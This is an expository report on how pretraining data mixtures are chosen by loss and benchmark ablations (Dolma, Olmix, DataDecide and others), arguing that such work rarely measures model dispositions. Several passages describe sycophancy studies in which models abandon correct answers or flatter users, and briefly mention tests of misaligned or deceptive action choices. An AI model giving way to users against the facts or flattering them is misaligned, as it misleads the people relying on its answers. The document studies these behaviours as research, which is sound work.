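# Why pretraining data ablations rarely measure dispositions

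## What data ablations are and what counts as a disposition

Developers train a large language model on a collection of documents split into tokens (words or pieces of words), repeatedly adjusting the model to give a higher probability to the token that comes next. They decide how much code and how many scientific papers to include, and which web pages to discard. To base these decisions on evidence, they run data ablations, which are experiments that train models the same way except for one change in the training data and then compare them.

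Data ablations nearly always compare models on prediction or knowledge, such as how well each model predicts unseen text or how many science questions it gets right. They seldom compare how the models behave, such as how readily they flatter, insult or deceive. Several explanations are possible, and they call for different remedies.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining is a short, late stage that follows on selected data. For Olmo 3, it used 100 billion tokens, under 2 percent of the pretraining total. The models then trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on their size, to learn to handle longer documents. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*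 (2026) places midtraining between the other stages in both compute and time, and lists adding new subject areas among its uses.

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant using example conversations, comparisons between better and worse replies, or reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that score well. The public talks to the post-trained model, but pretraining data ablations usually test only the base model.

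### A data ablation, step by step

The Allen Institute's earlier work offers a well-documented example, now a historical one. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, described how they assembled an English corpus of three trillion tokens from web pages, code, Reddit posts, academic papers, public-domain books and encyclopedias. Where earlier practice gave no clear recipe, they ran an ablation:

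1. Pick one decision about the data, such as whether to apply a filter. Prepare one dataset with the change (the intervention) and one without it (the baseline).
2. Train a model on each. The architecture and training settings stay the same, so that any difference in the results should come from the data. The Dolma team used a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
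3. Stop early. Training every model to completion would have cost too much, so the team ended each run at 150 billion tokens, about a twentieth of the corpus.
4. Give both models the same tests. The team chose eight datasets of questions on science, reading comprehension and common sense, partly because earlier language-model research had used them.
5. Adopt the version that scores better, unless something else (usually the amount of text left over) weighs against it.

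In step 4, the team compared the probabilities the model assigned to each question's listed options and took the most probable one as its choice. The models did not write answers, so the scores could not reflect tone.

Some results would have been hard to guess. A single rule that removes paragraphs without closing punctuation did better than both the full set of rules it came from and a rival set. The rival set combined with that rule did best. For Reddit, the team compared treating every post and comment as a separate document, joining comments into dialogues, and keeping whole threads together. Separate documents gave the best scores, and Dolma adopted them. A model trained on more dialogue might also converse differently, but the eight tests could not detect this.

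### Perplexity and bits per byte

Besides the question tests, Soldaini and colleagues tracked perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

Suppose a model processes "Helium is a gas." as four tokens and gives them probabilities of 1/16, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. The loss on each token, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, so the losses are 4, 1, 2 and 1. They total 8 bits, an average of 2 per token. Perplexity is 2 raised to that average, or 4. A model that always split its probability equally among four tokens, one of them correct, would have the same perplexity.

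Bits per byte (BPB) divides the same total loss by the length of the text in bytes. The sentence has 16 one-byte characters, so its BPB is 8/16, or 0.5. BPB is more useful than perplexity for comparing models that split text differently. A second model that splits the sentence into two tokens, with the same total loss of 8 bits, has a perplexity of 16 but still a BPB of 0.5. Within one ablation, the splitting stays fixed, so either measure works.

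The text can be an ordinary document or the correct answer to a test question. The mixture-selection method Olmix scores its models on correct answers. A test with correct answers that measures knowledge or skill is a capability benchmark, whether the score is a percentage or a loss.

### Capability and disposition

A capability is something a model can do. A disposition is a model's tendency to respond one way when it could also respond another, including its tone and the values it expresses. For example, knowing a fact is a capability, while standing by that fact when a user denies it is a disposition, and the same question can test both.

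Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, ran such a test with four-choice science questions. In one example, the model correctly answers helium. The researchers then add a line in which the user says they believe the answer is hydrogen, another of the options. The model switches to hydrogen, although its knowledge has not changed. This behaviour is usually called *sycophancy*, which *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) defines as aligning a response with the user's beliefs even when those beliefs are illogical or false.

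To ensure the models knew the answers, the researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly and still answered correctly when they swapped the letters or the wording of the options. On these questions, a wrong opinion from the user changed the answer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, 32.8 percent of the time. That figure is on the high side, because a question counted as changed if any one of its three wrong options changed the answer. When the user only expressed doubt and asked whether the model was sure, the rate was 38.6 percent for Llama, 10.7 percent for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.8 percent for Gemma-2-9B-it. Each model had a perfect score on its own set of questions before the user objected, so a knowledge benchmark would have shown no difference among the three on those sets, even though the rates at which they changed their answers differed almost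 fiftyfold.

Giving way to users and flattering them are also separable. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) used arithmetic problems such as 18 − 12 to distinguish a model that agrees with a user who is right from one that agrees and adds that the question was truly insightful. Both give the correct answer, so they get the same accuracy score.

Even this pair leaves the disposition open to interpretation. A model that drops a right answer may be deferring to the user, or it may be giving weight to any claim in its prompt, whoever makes it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes experiments to distinguish these explanations. In one, the user and an outside source each back a different wrong answer. In another, the user can no longer see the reply, which should matter if the model is seeking approval. Capability benchmarks seldom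 have this problem, because an answer to the helium question can be marked right or wrong without knowing why the model gave it.

The Dolma team tested filters for toxic text by measuring capabilities, although the filtering was meant to change a disposition. As Soldaini and colleagues noted, developers commonly remove such text to make a model less prone to producing it. The team trained two classifiers to flag hateful and obscene sentences in web pages, then ran an ablation at two settings. The strict setting removed roughly 29 to 35 percent of the content and the permissive one 5.5 to 7.3 percent. The strict filter generally gave better scores on the question tests, but the team chose the permissive one because the strict one would have left too little text.

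The published results of that ablation cover perplexity, the question tests and training loss, but not how often the models write something toxic. The closest measure is perplexity on posts from 4chan and Gab, two sites with a good deal of hate speech. It is a poor substitute because it measures how well a model predicts hateful posts it is already reading. A filter that worked perfectly might well raise this perplexity, which would conventionally count as a worse result.

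### The claim and its limits

Researchers rarely measure dispositions when they choose data mixtures, meaning the shares of training text that come from each source or topic. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods for choosing mixtures and sorts the signals that guide them into two groups: prediction loss and quantities computed from it, and scores on downstream tasks, such as accuracy. It briefly mentions that a narrow or biased mixture may complicate later safety training, but lists no method that measures whether it does.

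This report's claim that ablations rarely measure dispositions does not cover all research on training data. Some studies of AI safety and political bias measure dispositions directly. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI and compared how often they chose misaligned actions. They wanted to learn how the data affects behaviour, not to choose a mixture for a product.

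The claim also covers only what developers publish. When the Dolma team reviewed the documentation for leading models, they found few details on pretraining data for GPT-4 and almost none for Claude. A company could be running disposition tests on every candidate mixture without outsiders knowing.

### Four candidate reasons

Research on data mixtures usually states its goal as a formula that leaves dispositions out. In the version that Chen, Miao and colleagues give, *k* lists each data source's share of the training data, θ(*k*) is the model trained on that mixture, and the best mixture is the *k* that minimises *L*(θ(*k*)), the loss on held-out text. A method that minimises this loss does not measure how often the model flatters users. But the formula only partly explains the omission, since it would work equally well with a flattery rate in place of *L*, or with a weighted sum of the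 two. Researchers would then have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a less flattering model, and avoiding that decision may be part of the appeal of using loss.

Mixture research uses small proxy models to predict which data will suit a larger target model, but small models lack some abilities altogether. The Dolma team trained models on mixtures with 0, 5 and 15 percent code and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. All of them scored zero, even after further training on the problems themselves, so the test could not be used to rank the mixtures. When the team instead trained the models to solve the problems by writing short programs, the scores rose to 11.8, 14.2 and 14.7 percent, which showed a benefit from code. Disposition tests could fail in the same way, because a model that cannot follow a story about deceiving its developers cannot show a preference about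 doing so. The GSM8K result also suggests that a different test will sometimes detect a difference that the first one missed.

**Tests on base models are unsound.** A base model has no settled role, so it is unclear whose disposition a test would measure. Chen, Ying and colleagues ran into this problem when they repeated their experiment on the base version of Llama. Their original prompt used the sentence "I believe the answer is (B)", which relies on a convention from post-training that "I" is the user and "you" is the model. They replaced it with a bare assertion that the answer is B. But this leaves no user for the model to please, so the new test arguably measures something else.

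The base and post-trained models shared seven of the ten attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that did most to carry the wrong claim. Post-training more than doubled the average effect of the leading heads, from 0.051 to 0.116, but barely changed the heads that retrieve answers. Something like the disposition was therefore present in a weaker form before post-training. This evidence covers one model family and one behaviour, and it does not show that a base model's score would predict the finished assistant's score.

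**Developers expect post-training to settle behaviour.** Tice and colleagues describe and dispute an assumption behind most alignment work, that pretraining yields a fairly neutral model whose values and habits come from later stages. Developers often act in line with this assumption. The Dolma team inferred from Meta's account of Llama 2 that the company had not filtered toxic text out of the pretraining data and had left the problem to a later stage. Sycophancy, too, is usually attributed to post-training. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* cites recent research that attributes it to reinforcement learning from human feedback. If later training overwrites whatever dispositions the data produced, measuring them in a pretraining ablation wastes computing time. But if it only weakens them, developers choose part of a model's character whenever they choose a data mixture, without measuring the effect.

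## Olmix: choosing a training mixture by how well models predict correct answers

The Allen Institute for AI has published how it chose the data mixture for Olmo 3, so outsiders can check which measurements it used. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which sets the share of training text that comes from each domain. A domain is any group of documents, such as web pages about health or programs in Python. To find good shares, the researchers train many very small models on different mixtures and measure how well each one predicts the correct answers to test questions.

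### The score

With *m* domains, a mixture *p* is a list of *m* shares that add up to 1. A model trained on that mixture gets a score *f*ᵢ(*p*) on each of *n* tests. The score is the bits per byte (BPB) of the correct answer, so lower is better. The researchers look for the *p* that minimises the mean:

(1/*n*) × [*f*₁(*p*) + *f*₂(*p*) + … + *f*ₙ(*p*)]

The main experiments in Olmix used 52 tests of mathematics, code and question answering. The questions cover common sense, school and university subjects, trivia and reading comprehension. Each score depends on the probability the model gives to existing text, not on anything the model writes. For a question, that text is the correct answer, and for a mathematics or programming problem, it is a solution written by a person.

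This scoring method suits small models. Even a model that cannot solve a problem, like those that scored zero on school math in the Dolma experiments, gives the correct solution some probability, and better training data can raise that probability.

The mean also reflects a judgement about what matters. Seventeen of the 52 tests are one set of short programming problems, each in a different language. Each version counts as much as a whole trivia test, so the set makes up about a third of the score. Every test has correct answers, including SocialIQA, which asks about social situations.

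### From a swarm of small models to a mixture

The researchers first draw random mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to produce shares that add up to 1. They centre it on the natural distribution, in which each domain's share is proportional to its size. When the domains are web topics, many of these mixtures leave out some topics, which helps to show which ones the model is better off without.

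Chen, Murray and colleagues then trained one proxy model with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens from each mixture, and these models formed the swarm. The proxies are useful only if a mixture that works well for a tiny model also works well for a larger one, so the researchers also trained 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared the two rankings by mean BPB. The rank correlation was 0.896, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Proxies with 1 million parameters reached only 0.73, which the researchers considered too unreliable. Both correlations are based on mean BPB, so neither measures whether the mixtures would also rank similarly at both model sizes by how much the models flatter.

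The next step is a regression, which estimates the score of mixtures that nobody has tried. For each test *i*, the researchers fit a log-linear curve:

*f̂*ᵢ(*p*) = *c*ᵢ + exp(*A*ᵢ₁*p*₁ + *A*ᵢ₂*p*₂ + … + *A*ᵢₘ*p*ₘ)

Here *c*ᵢ is a floor that no mixture can get below, and *A*ᵢⱼ describes how domain *j* affects test *i*, with more negative values meaning that the domain helps more. In an invented example, a Python test has a floor of 0.4 and there are two domains, code with a coefficient of −1.5 and web pages with −0.2. At 10 percent code, the exponent is −0.33 and the predicted score is 1.12 BPB. At 30 percent code, the exponent is −0.59 and the predicted score falls to 0.95.

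Each curve has *m* + 1 unknowns, so fitting it takes at least *m* + 1 proxies. The researchers recommend at least 3(*m* + 1), which gave mixtures close to the best they found in trials with 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains. Some earlier work had assumed that the number of proxies must grow with the square of the number of domains.

Finally, a solver looks for the mixture with the best predicted score, under two restrictions:

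minimise (1/*n*) Σᵢ *f̂*ᵢ(*p*) + λ*D*(*p*, *p*₀), subject to *p*ⱼ ≤ *kN*ⱼ/*R* for every domain *j*

The term *D*(*p*, *p*₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the mixture has moved from the natural distribution *p*₀, and λ sets the term's weight. The constraint in the second half of the line limits repetition. If domain *j* has *N*ⱼ tokens and the full training run will use *R* tokens, the model sees each document in that domain at most *k* times on average. The researchers set λ to 0.05 and *k* to 4.

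Olmix includes the distance penalty because it improved the results. Without it, the solver found mixtures with better predicted scores, but 1-billion-parameter models trained on them did worse. The predictions contain errors, and a solver with no penalty tends to choose mixtures whose performance is overestimated. The penalty is also the only part of the formula that limits changes in properties the tests do not cover, and it does so crudely, by discouraging any large change to the mixture.

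### What the swarm costs

A common estimate of training compute, in arithmetic operations, is 6 × parameters × tokens. By this estimate, one proxy takes 6 × 30 million × 3 billion, or 5.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. With 24 domains, the recommended swarm has 3 × 25 = 75 proxies, which take about 4.1 × 10¹⁹ operations in total. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations, so the swarm adds about 7 percent. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of the smaller Olmo 3, the swarm adds less than 0.02 percent.

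Developers keep changing their data, so one swarm of proxy runs is not enough. Chen, Murray and colleagues simulated a project that begins with 24 web topics, goes through five changes and ends with 64 domains. Choosing the mixture from scratch after each change took 832 proxy runs, or about three quarters of the compute for that 1-billion-parameter model. Mixture reuse takes less compute because it freezes the proportions among domains that have not changed and treats them as one. For example, if three domains have shares of 25, 25 and 50 percent and a fourth arrives, the researchers need to find only the split between the old group and the new domain. If the old group gets 40 percent and the new domain 60, the final shares are 10, 10, 20 and 60 percent. Mixture reuse needed 216 runs, or about a fifth of the compute for the 1-billion-parameter model.

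Testing dispositions would not require more training, because researchers could run additional tests on the same proxy models. This would add only the time needed to run and grade the tests, provided that models this small give usable results.

### What the method changed

In the simulated project, starting afresh each time improved the mean BPB of 1-billion-parameter models by 12.2 percent over the natural distribution. Full reuse improved it by 11.6 percent, and partial reuse, which recalculates a few more of the shares, by 12.0 percent. The best mixture from partial reuse reached the natural distribution's final score in about 20,000 training steps instead of 61,000. The gain depends on how much data is available. When the researchers planned for a run of 6 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion, the limit on repeating data tightened and the improvement fell to about 7 percent.

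The mixtures themselves changed a great deal. The shares below come from the best-scoring run of each procedure.

| Domain | Natural share | Starting afresh | Partial reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages on politics | 9.8% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Web pages on religion | 4.4% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Web pages on social life | 3.5% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Web pages on science, mathematics and technology | 6.8% | 7.7% | 8.9% |
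| Python code | 0.3% | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| FineMath (web pages that teach mathematics) | 0.5% | 13.6% | 13.6% |

FineMath has 34 billion tokens. Four repetitions make up 13.6 percent of a run of 1 trillion tokens, so only the limit on repetition stopped FineMath's share from growing further.

The web pages whose share of the mixture fell the most include those where people argue about politics, discuss their faith and talk about their relationships. Such text plausibly affects a model's tone and the values it expresses, but the 52 tests could not detect a change in either. Less political argument could make a model more even-handed, or it could narrow the model's range of views.

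The procedures in the last two columns both improved the score by about 12 percent, yet one mixture has three times as much political web text as the other. The mixture with more political web text has a smaller share of academic PDFs on politics (0.2 percent, compared with 3.9 percent). If mixtures this different score almost equally well, a developer could probably choose among them for other reasons and lose little capability.

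For the real model, the developers used a slightly different version, with about five proxies per domain and 54 tests. On web text, *Olmo 3* reports a mean improvement of 0.056 BPB over the natural distribution in 1-billion-parameter models. The largest gain on any test was 0.209. Thirteen tests got worse, none by more than 0.035, and the team accepted those losses to improve the mean. When the developers replaced the tests with sets that emphasised question answering, mathematics or code, each set produced a mixture that favoured the ability it measured. The choice of tests therefore shapes the training data, and a property that no test measures influences the mixture only by accident.

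### What other methods optimise

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) developed an earlier version of the swarm approach in *RegMix*. They trained 512 proxies on different mixtures of 17 domains from the Pile, a public collection of text. They fitted a regression to predict one number, the loss on held-out pages from the Pile's general web section. They estimated that this took about 2 percent of the compute needed to train one 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens. When they ranked 64 models of that size by predicted loss, the correlation with the true ranking was 0.97.

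RegMix's proxy models nominally had 1 million parameters, the size that Chen, Murray and colleagues found unreliable. But after examining the RegMix code, they concluded that the models had closer to 15 million by their own way of counting. Much of the gap probably comes from embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, which RegMix leaves out of its parameter counts.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues note that users can set RegMix's objective to the loss on a domain or a score on a benchmark. They chose web loss, then tested the resulting models on 13 benchmarks of reasoning, reading and general knowledge.

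*Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models*, a survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), describes two other well-known methods that also use loss. DoReMi trains a reference model, then trains a proxy and tracks its excess loss in each domain, which is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's. As the proxy trains, DoReMi raises the weight of domains where the excess is large, so that no domain falls far behind. It then averages the weights over the run to get the mixture for the target model. Data Mixing Laws fits an exponential curve to the loss on each held-out domain and minimises a weighted sum of the predicted losses. Olmix adapted its log-linear curve from this method, replacing loss on held-out documents with loss on correct answers.

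CLIMB builds on RegMix by training its proxy models in several rounds. In the comparison by Chen, Murray and colleagues, CLIMB fits one regression to a combined performance score, while Olmix fits a separate regression for each test.

| Method | What it optimises | Models trained to find the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Olmix | Mean BPB of correct answers on 52 tests | 3(*m* + 1) proxies of 30 million parameters for *m* domains |
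| RegMix | Loss on held-out general web pages | 512 proxies of 1 million parameters for 17 domains |
| DoReMi | The largest excess loss in any training domain | One reference model and one proxy |
| Data Mixing Laws | Weighted sum of losses on held-out domains | 20 mixtures of 7 domains, with proxies of 70 to 410 million parameters |
| CLIMB | A combined performance score | 112 proxies of 350 million parameters for 21 domains |

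The two surveys suggest that these methods are typical. Liu, Chen and colleagues define the best model as the one with the highest overall performance on downstream tasks, and explain that researchers usually minimise loss as a stand-in. They compare five methods that fit a curve or regression to proxy results, and all five minimise loss on held-out text. In their 2026 survey, Chen, Miao and colleagues likewise find that most methods use validation loss to guide the mixture. One exception is Data Mixing Agent, which trains a controller to adjust the mixture during pretraining and rewards it for good results on downstream tests.

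One method in the 2026 survey, AutoMixAlign, comes closer to measuring dispositions. It chooses the data mixture for direct preference optimisation, a form of post-training that uses pairs of better and worse replies. Like DoReMi, it uses excess loss to choose the mixture. But the loss at this stage depends on which reply in each pair the model makes more likely, so it can reflect a preference for honest replies over flattering ones. Loss can therefore measure a disposition if researchers compute it on suitable text, but they seldom test pretraining mixtures this way.

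### What average loss misses

A disposition may have little effect on average loss. Suppose a model trained on a new mixture is more likely to begin its replies with praise than a model trained on the old one. In the held-out text, the choice between praising and getting to the point arises at one token in 10,000. The two models' losses differ by 0.5 nats at those tokens and are equal everywhere else. (A nat is the unit of loss when using the natural logarithm, and equals about 1.44 bits.)

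A change of 0.5 nats multiplies or divides a probability by about 1.65. The chance of opening with praise could rise from 30 to 49 percent, which regular users would probably notice, but the average loss would change by only 0.5/10,000, or 0.00005 nats per token.

At four bytes per token, that is about 0.00002 BPB. When Chen, Murray and colleagues tested two ways of sampling mixtures, they described mean scores of 0.763 and 0.765 as roughly similar, and that difference is about a hundred times as large. The comparison is loose, since their scores come from test answers and the example uses running text, but it indicates that a researcher who looked only at average loss would treat the two models as the same.

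Even a detectable change could mislead, as with perplexity on hateful posts. If the held-out text contains a lot of praise, the regression would favour the mixture that produced the flattery.

Olmix avoids the dilution because it scores only the answers rather than whole documents. But an answer such as "helium" contains no token where the model could praise the user. The disposition therefore has a weight of zero in the score instead of one in 10,000, so a more precise measurement would not reveal it.

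*Olmo 3* addresses part of this problem with masked perplexity, which scores a model only on tokens that are difficult to learn, and applies it to two collections of chatbot conversations. Selecting tokens this way could also isolate the moments when a model flatters or contradicts a user. But the current measure gives a model a better score for predicting whatever the chatbots in those conversations wrote, including flattery.

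### The case for using loss

Researchers have good reasons to rely on loss. It takes little compute to measure, needs no human or AI grader, and changes smoothly even in models too small to answer a question. It also tends to predict how well a model performs on tasks. Liu, Zheng and colleagues found strong correlations between loss and benchmark scores, and loss on general web text predicted the scores better than loss on Wikipedia did. Liu, Chen and colleagues cite work in which a power law links perplexity to performance on downstream tasks.

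The evidence is weaker for choosing mixtures than for choosing a model's size. Liu, Chen and colleagues point to studies in which supposedly optimal mixtures were only slightly better than giving every domain an equal share, or were worse. They call for research on whether loss tracks task performance in this setting. Olmix's gain of about 12 percent counts against pessimism about optimised mixtures in general, but the Olmix researchers measured it at 1 billion parameters, with the same kind of score they had optimised. Olmix lists validation at larger scales as future work.

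Benchmarks have drawbacks too. Chen, Miao and colleagues note that downstream scores depend more on the choice of tasks, the wording of prompts and statistical noise. Some capability benchmarks are already too noisy to guide small experiments, and disposition tests would share these weaknesses.

However, the defence applies only to capabilities. Better prediction helps a model with chemistry and programming because both have right answers, and a model that has learned more gives those answers a higher probability. A flattering reply and a blunt one can both be fluent and factually correct. Learning more about language makes a model better at producing either, but does not determine which it will favour. In the sycophancy experiment, models with perfect scores gave in to users at very different rates.

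Chen, Miao and colleagues also warn that a validation set covering only some kinds of task will mislead the choice of mixture. They mean capabilities and subject areas, but the warning applies equally to dispositions. People ask chatbots for reassurance, criticism and advice, and a set of questions with fixed answers covers little of that.

### Where a disposition could enter the formula

Researchers could give every proxy a flattery test and fit a curve *ĝ*(*p*) to the results, as they do for the other tests. The simplest option would be to add flattery to the mean as a 53rd test. Its weight would then be 1/53, or less than 2 percent, so slightly better Python scores could offset a large rise in flattery.

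A separate penalty would let developers set the weight themselves:

minimise (1/*n*) Σᵢ *f̂*ᵢ(*p*) + λ*D*(*p*, *p*₀) + μ*ĝ*(*p*)

μ sets how large a rise in BPB they would accept for a given fall in flattery. Choosing μ is awkward, but they already make comparable choices when they let one set of programming problems count for a third of the score.

Alternatively, they could set a maximum, *ĝ*(*p*) ≤ τ, and look for the most capable mixture that respects it. This avoids having to price flattery in BPB. It also fits easily into the existing calculation. If *ĝ* has the same log-linear form as the other curves, with floor *c* and coefficients *a*ⱼ, then the condition *c* + exp(*a*₁*p*₁ + … + *a*ₘ*p*ₘ) ≤ τ is equivalent to:

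*a*₁*p*₁ + … + *a*ₘ*p*ₘ ≤ ln(τ − *c*)

For example, with a floor of 5 percent and a maximum of 15 percent, the weighted sum on the left must not exceed ln(0.10), or about −2.3. This limit is linear in the shares, like the limit on repetition, so the same solver could handle it. If the maximum is at or below the floor, no mixture can satisfy the limit, and the developers would learn that changing the proportions of their existing data is not enough.

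The mathematics is therefore a small obstacle. It is harder to find a flattery score that is meaningful in a base model with 30 million parameters and that ranks mixtures in the same order there as in a larger model. Researchers could check whether the rankings match by training small and large models on the same mixtures, as Chen, Murray and colleagues did for BPB.

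## DataDecide: which tests give a usable signal in small experiments

Checking whether the data that wins at a small model size also wins at a large one is expensive, because it requires training large models on the losing data too. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) did this for 25 corpora. How often results from small models correctly predicted which of two corpora was better at the large size depended heavily on the test.

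### The experiment

The researchers trained 1,050 models, using three seeds for each combination of 25 corpora and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. A seed sets a model's random starting point and the order of its training data, so runs that differ only in seed show how much results vary by chance. Each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, or 100 billion tokens for the largest.

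The 1-billion-parameter models are the targets, and all three of their runs finished. At smaller sizes, the second and third runs stopped if they reached a quarter of a target run's compute. The whole project took about 820,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s.

The corpora reflect choices that developers often face. Some are well-known collections, such as Dolma, C4 and FineWeb-Edu (web pages that a classifier rated as educational). Others are variations, such as Dolma without code, Dolma without Reddit, blends of two collections, and the same web pages with stricter or looser quality filters.

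DataDecide tested all its models on the same ten multiple-choice benchmarks. ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA cover science, and MMLU covers school and university subjects. HellaSwag, PIQA, CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande test everyday reasoning, SocialIQA covers social situations, and BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about passages.

### Decision accuracy

For each pair of corpora, the better one is the one with the higher mean score across the three target models. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which the small models pick the same winner:

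decision accuracy = (1/|*P*|) Σ 𝟙[sign(*ŷ*_A − *ŷ*_B) = sign(*y*_A − *y*_B)]

*P* is the set of all pairs, *ŷ* is a corpus's predicted score and *y* is its mean score at the target size. When the researchers simply rank small models, *ŷ* is the small model's score. The term 𝟙[…] equals 1 if the two signs match and 0 if they do not. An invented example with three corpora:

| Corpus | Small model's score | Target models' mean score |
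|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 55 |
| B | 43 | 52 |
| C | 38 | 47 |

The small models' scores correctly rank A and B above C, but wrongly rank B above A. Two of the three pairs are right, so decision accuracy is 67 percent. Guessing would average 50 percent. A developer who relied on the small models would choose B and lose 3 points. Decision accuracy does not reflect the size of such losses, so swapping two nearly equal corpora counts as much as swapping the best and the worst.

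The 25 corpora form 300 pairs. Ranking the corpora by the average ten-benchmark score of models with 150 million parameters put about 80 percent of the pairs in the correct order and got about 60 pairs wrong. Estimating compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, training one of these models takes about 2 percent of the compute of a target model. Training one on each of the 25 corpora therefore takes about half the compute of training one target model.

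Using more compute for the small models steadily improved the decisions. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several sizes, but none did better than ranking models of a single size for the same compute. Ranking at one size cannot predict that a corpus that does worse at small sizes will overtake another at larger ones. The researchers often saw such crossings, although they could not easily distinguish them from chance variation.

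### Why some benchmarks work better than others

ARC Easy gave useful rankings with the 4-million-parameter models, which used roughly 100,000 times less compute than a target run. BoolQ did little better than guessing until the researchers used partly trained copies of the target models. HellaSwag, SocialIQA and WinoGrande were uninformative up to a certain amount of compute and then improved.

How a benchmark is scored also matters. If better data raises the correct option's probability from 10 to 20 percent but another option stays ahead, accuracy does not change. At most small sizes, the probability that the small models gave the correct answer predicted the target models' accuracy at least as well as the small models' accuracy did. On two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, using this probability instead of accuracy raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80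 percent. As the small models approached the target models' compute, accuracy tended to become the better predictor.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the DataDecide models to compare the usual scores with BPB on the correct answers. The table gives the decision accuracy of 150-million-parameter models.

| Benchmark | Usual score | BPB |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 93% | 93% |
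| MMLU | 89% | 92% |
| HellaSwag | 74% | 95% |
| PIQA | 73% | 73% |
| MBPP (programming) | 68% | 95% |
| SocialIQA | 55% | 80% |
| Minerva MATH | 51% | 90% |

BoolQ had a decision accuracy of about 50 percent with its usual score and 64 percent with BPB.

The improvement in mathematics is less useful than it looks, because Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the same score at both sizes. The 90 percent means that BPB in small models predicts BPB in large ones. When Magnusson and colleagues used answer probabilities in small models to predict accuracy in large ones, decision accuracy stayed near chance on two mathematics benchmarks. A disposition test could have the same problem. The probability a small model assigns to a flattering reply might predict the probability a larger model assigns to it, but not how often the larger model flatters.

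### Do rankings carry over in general?

There is good evidence that the effects of data on prediction loss carry over from small models to larger ones. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models on ten different datasets and compared their losses on six collections of text and questions. The losses of 57-million-parameter models generally correlated strongly with those of 760-million-parameter models, which used 175 times as much compute. This held even on some tests where the small models' accuracy was no better than guessing. The correlation was weaker on two question-answering sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, when the small models had 40 million parameters.

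A test can therefore be informative before a model can pass it, which is encouraging for disposition tests, although the evidence concerns loss. Khaddaj and colleagues begin by asking whether removing a data source would make a model more toxic, but then measure how well models predict text and answers.

A developer also needs the ranking of mixtures to hold after post-training. *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) trained models on nine mixtures, fine-tuned them on example instructions and replies, and correlated their scores on 20 benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. The average correlation was 0.49 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.59 for models with 1 billion. For the smaller models, it was negative on WinoGrande (−0.31) and on MNLI (−0.34), a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Each correlation rests on only nine mixtures, so the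 figures for single benchmarks are rough. Developers use WinoGrande as a standard benchmark for choosing pretraining data without showing that its rankings hold after fine-tuning.

Fan and colleagues also measured confidence, the average probability a model gives to the answer it picks. Confidence is closer to a disposition than accuracy is, because models with the same accuracy can differ in confidence. Its average correlation across fine-tuning was 0.66 in the smaller models, higher than for accuracy, but only 0.41 in the larger ones. Small models can give a stable reading of a property other than correctness, although that reading may become less reliable as models grow.

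### Signal and noise

A benchmark ranks corpora well when the differences between corpora are large compared with chance variation. Heineman and colleagues express this as a ratio:

- **Signal** is the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the mean score. The models have similar training compute but different data.
- **Noise** is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), divided by their mean.

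Across benchmarks, neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, but signal divided by noise did, with a correlation of 0.79. HellaSwag had little noise but also little difference between corpora, while ARC Challenge had a lot of noise and large differences between corpora.

The direct way to measure a benchmark's noise is to train the same model many times, and comparing checkpoints from a single run is a shortcut. To check the shortcut, the researchers trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, ten with different starting points and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run (*R*² of 0.82 for starting points and 0.86 for data order). A developer can therefore estimate which benchmarks are noisy without training extra models.

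Averaging the last few checkpoints of both the small and the large models raised decision accuracy from 68.9 to 71.3 percent for a combined score over 30 benchmarks. Adding questions beyond about 1,000 barely improved some benchmarks, and a sample of 1,000 ARC Easy questions ranked corpora better than all of MMLU, which is more than ten times as long. Choosing better questions helped in some cases. For example, the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than the full test. In 20 subjects, at least 5 percent of the questions contained errors, and ten of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

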